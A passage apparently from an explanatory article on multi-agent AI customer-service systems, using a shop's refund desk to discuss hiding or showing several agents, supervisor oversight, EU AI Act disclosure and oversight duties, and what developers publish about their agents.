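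Some products hide the team and present one agent to the user. This simplifies the conversation, but differences between the hidden agents then look like random behavior by the visible one.

Scibelli and colleagues argue that users notice hidden coordination through its effects, such as inconsistent answers or sudden delays, which make it hard to form a stable picture of the system. But showing several agents means the supervisor must keep track of them all, and Lopez and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that separate voices keep distrust from spreading. A shop could use one voice for customers and add a small label on the supervisor's screen that names the agent behind each decision. It would also need to decide who is responsible for mistakes, because, as Mirsky and colleagues observe, connecting agents to one another doesn't determine who is responsible for each part of a job.

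### What the law requires and what developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of these measures, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These systems must automatically record events and come with instructions that help the organisations using them interpret their output. The people who oversee them must be able to understand their capabilities and limits, override their decisions and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

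An ordinary refund desk probably wouldn't count as high-risk. A more general rule requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The shop could comply by adding "You are chatting with an AI" to its replies. It wouldn't have to tell the customer that there are three agents with different objectives, or which of them refused the refund.

Developers also disclose some information voluntarily. The AI Agent Index, an academic survey of what developers publish about their agents, found in 2025 that developers generally shared plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety and risk management. A supervisor could learn from such material which tools an agent can use, but the shop would still have to test its own agents to learn how the three of them divide up borderline refunds.
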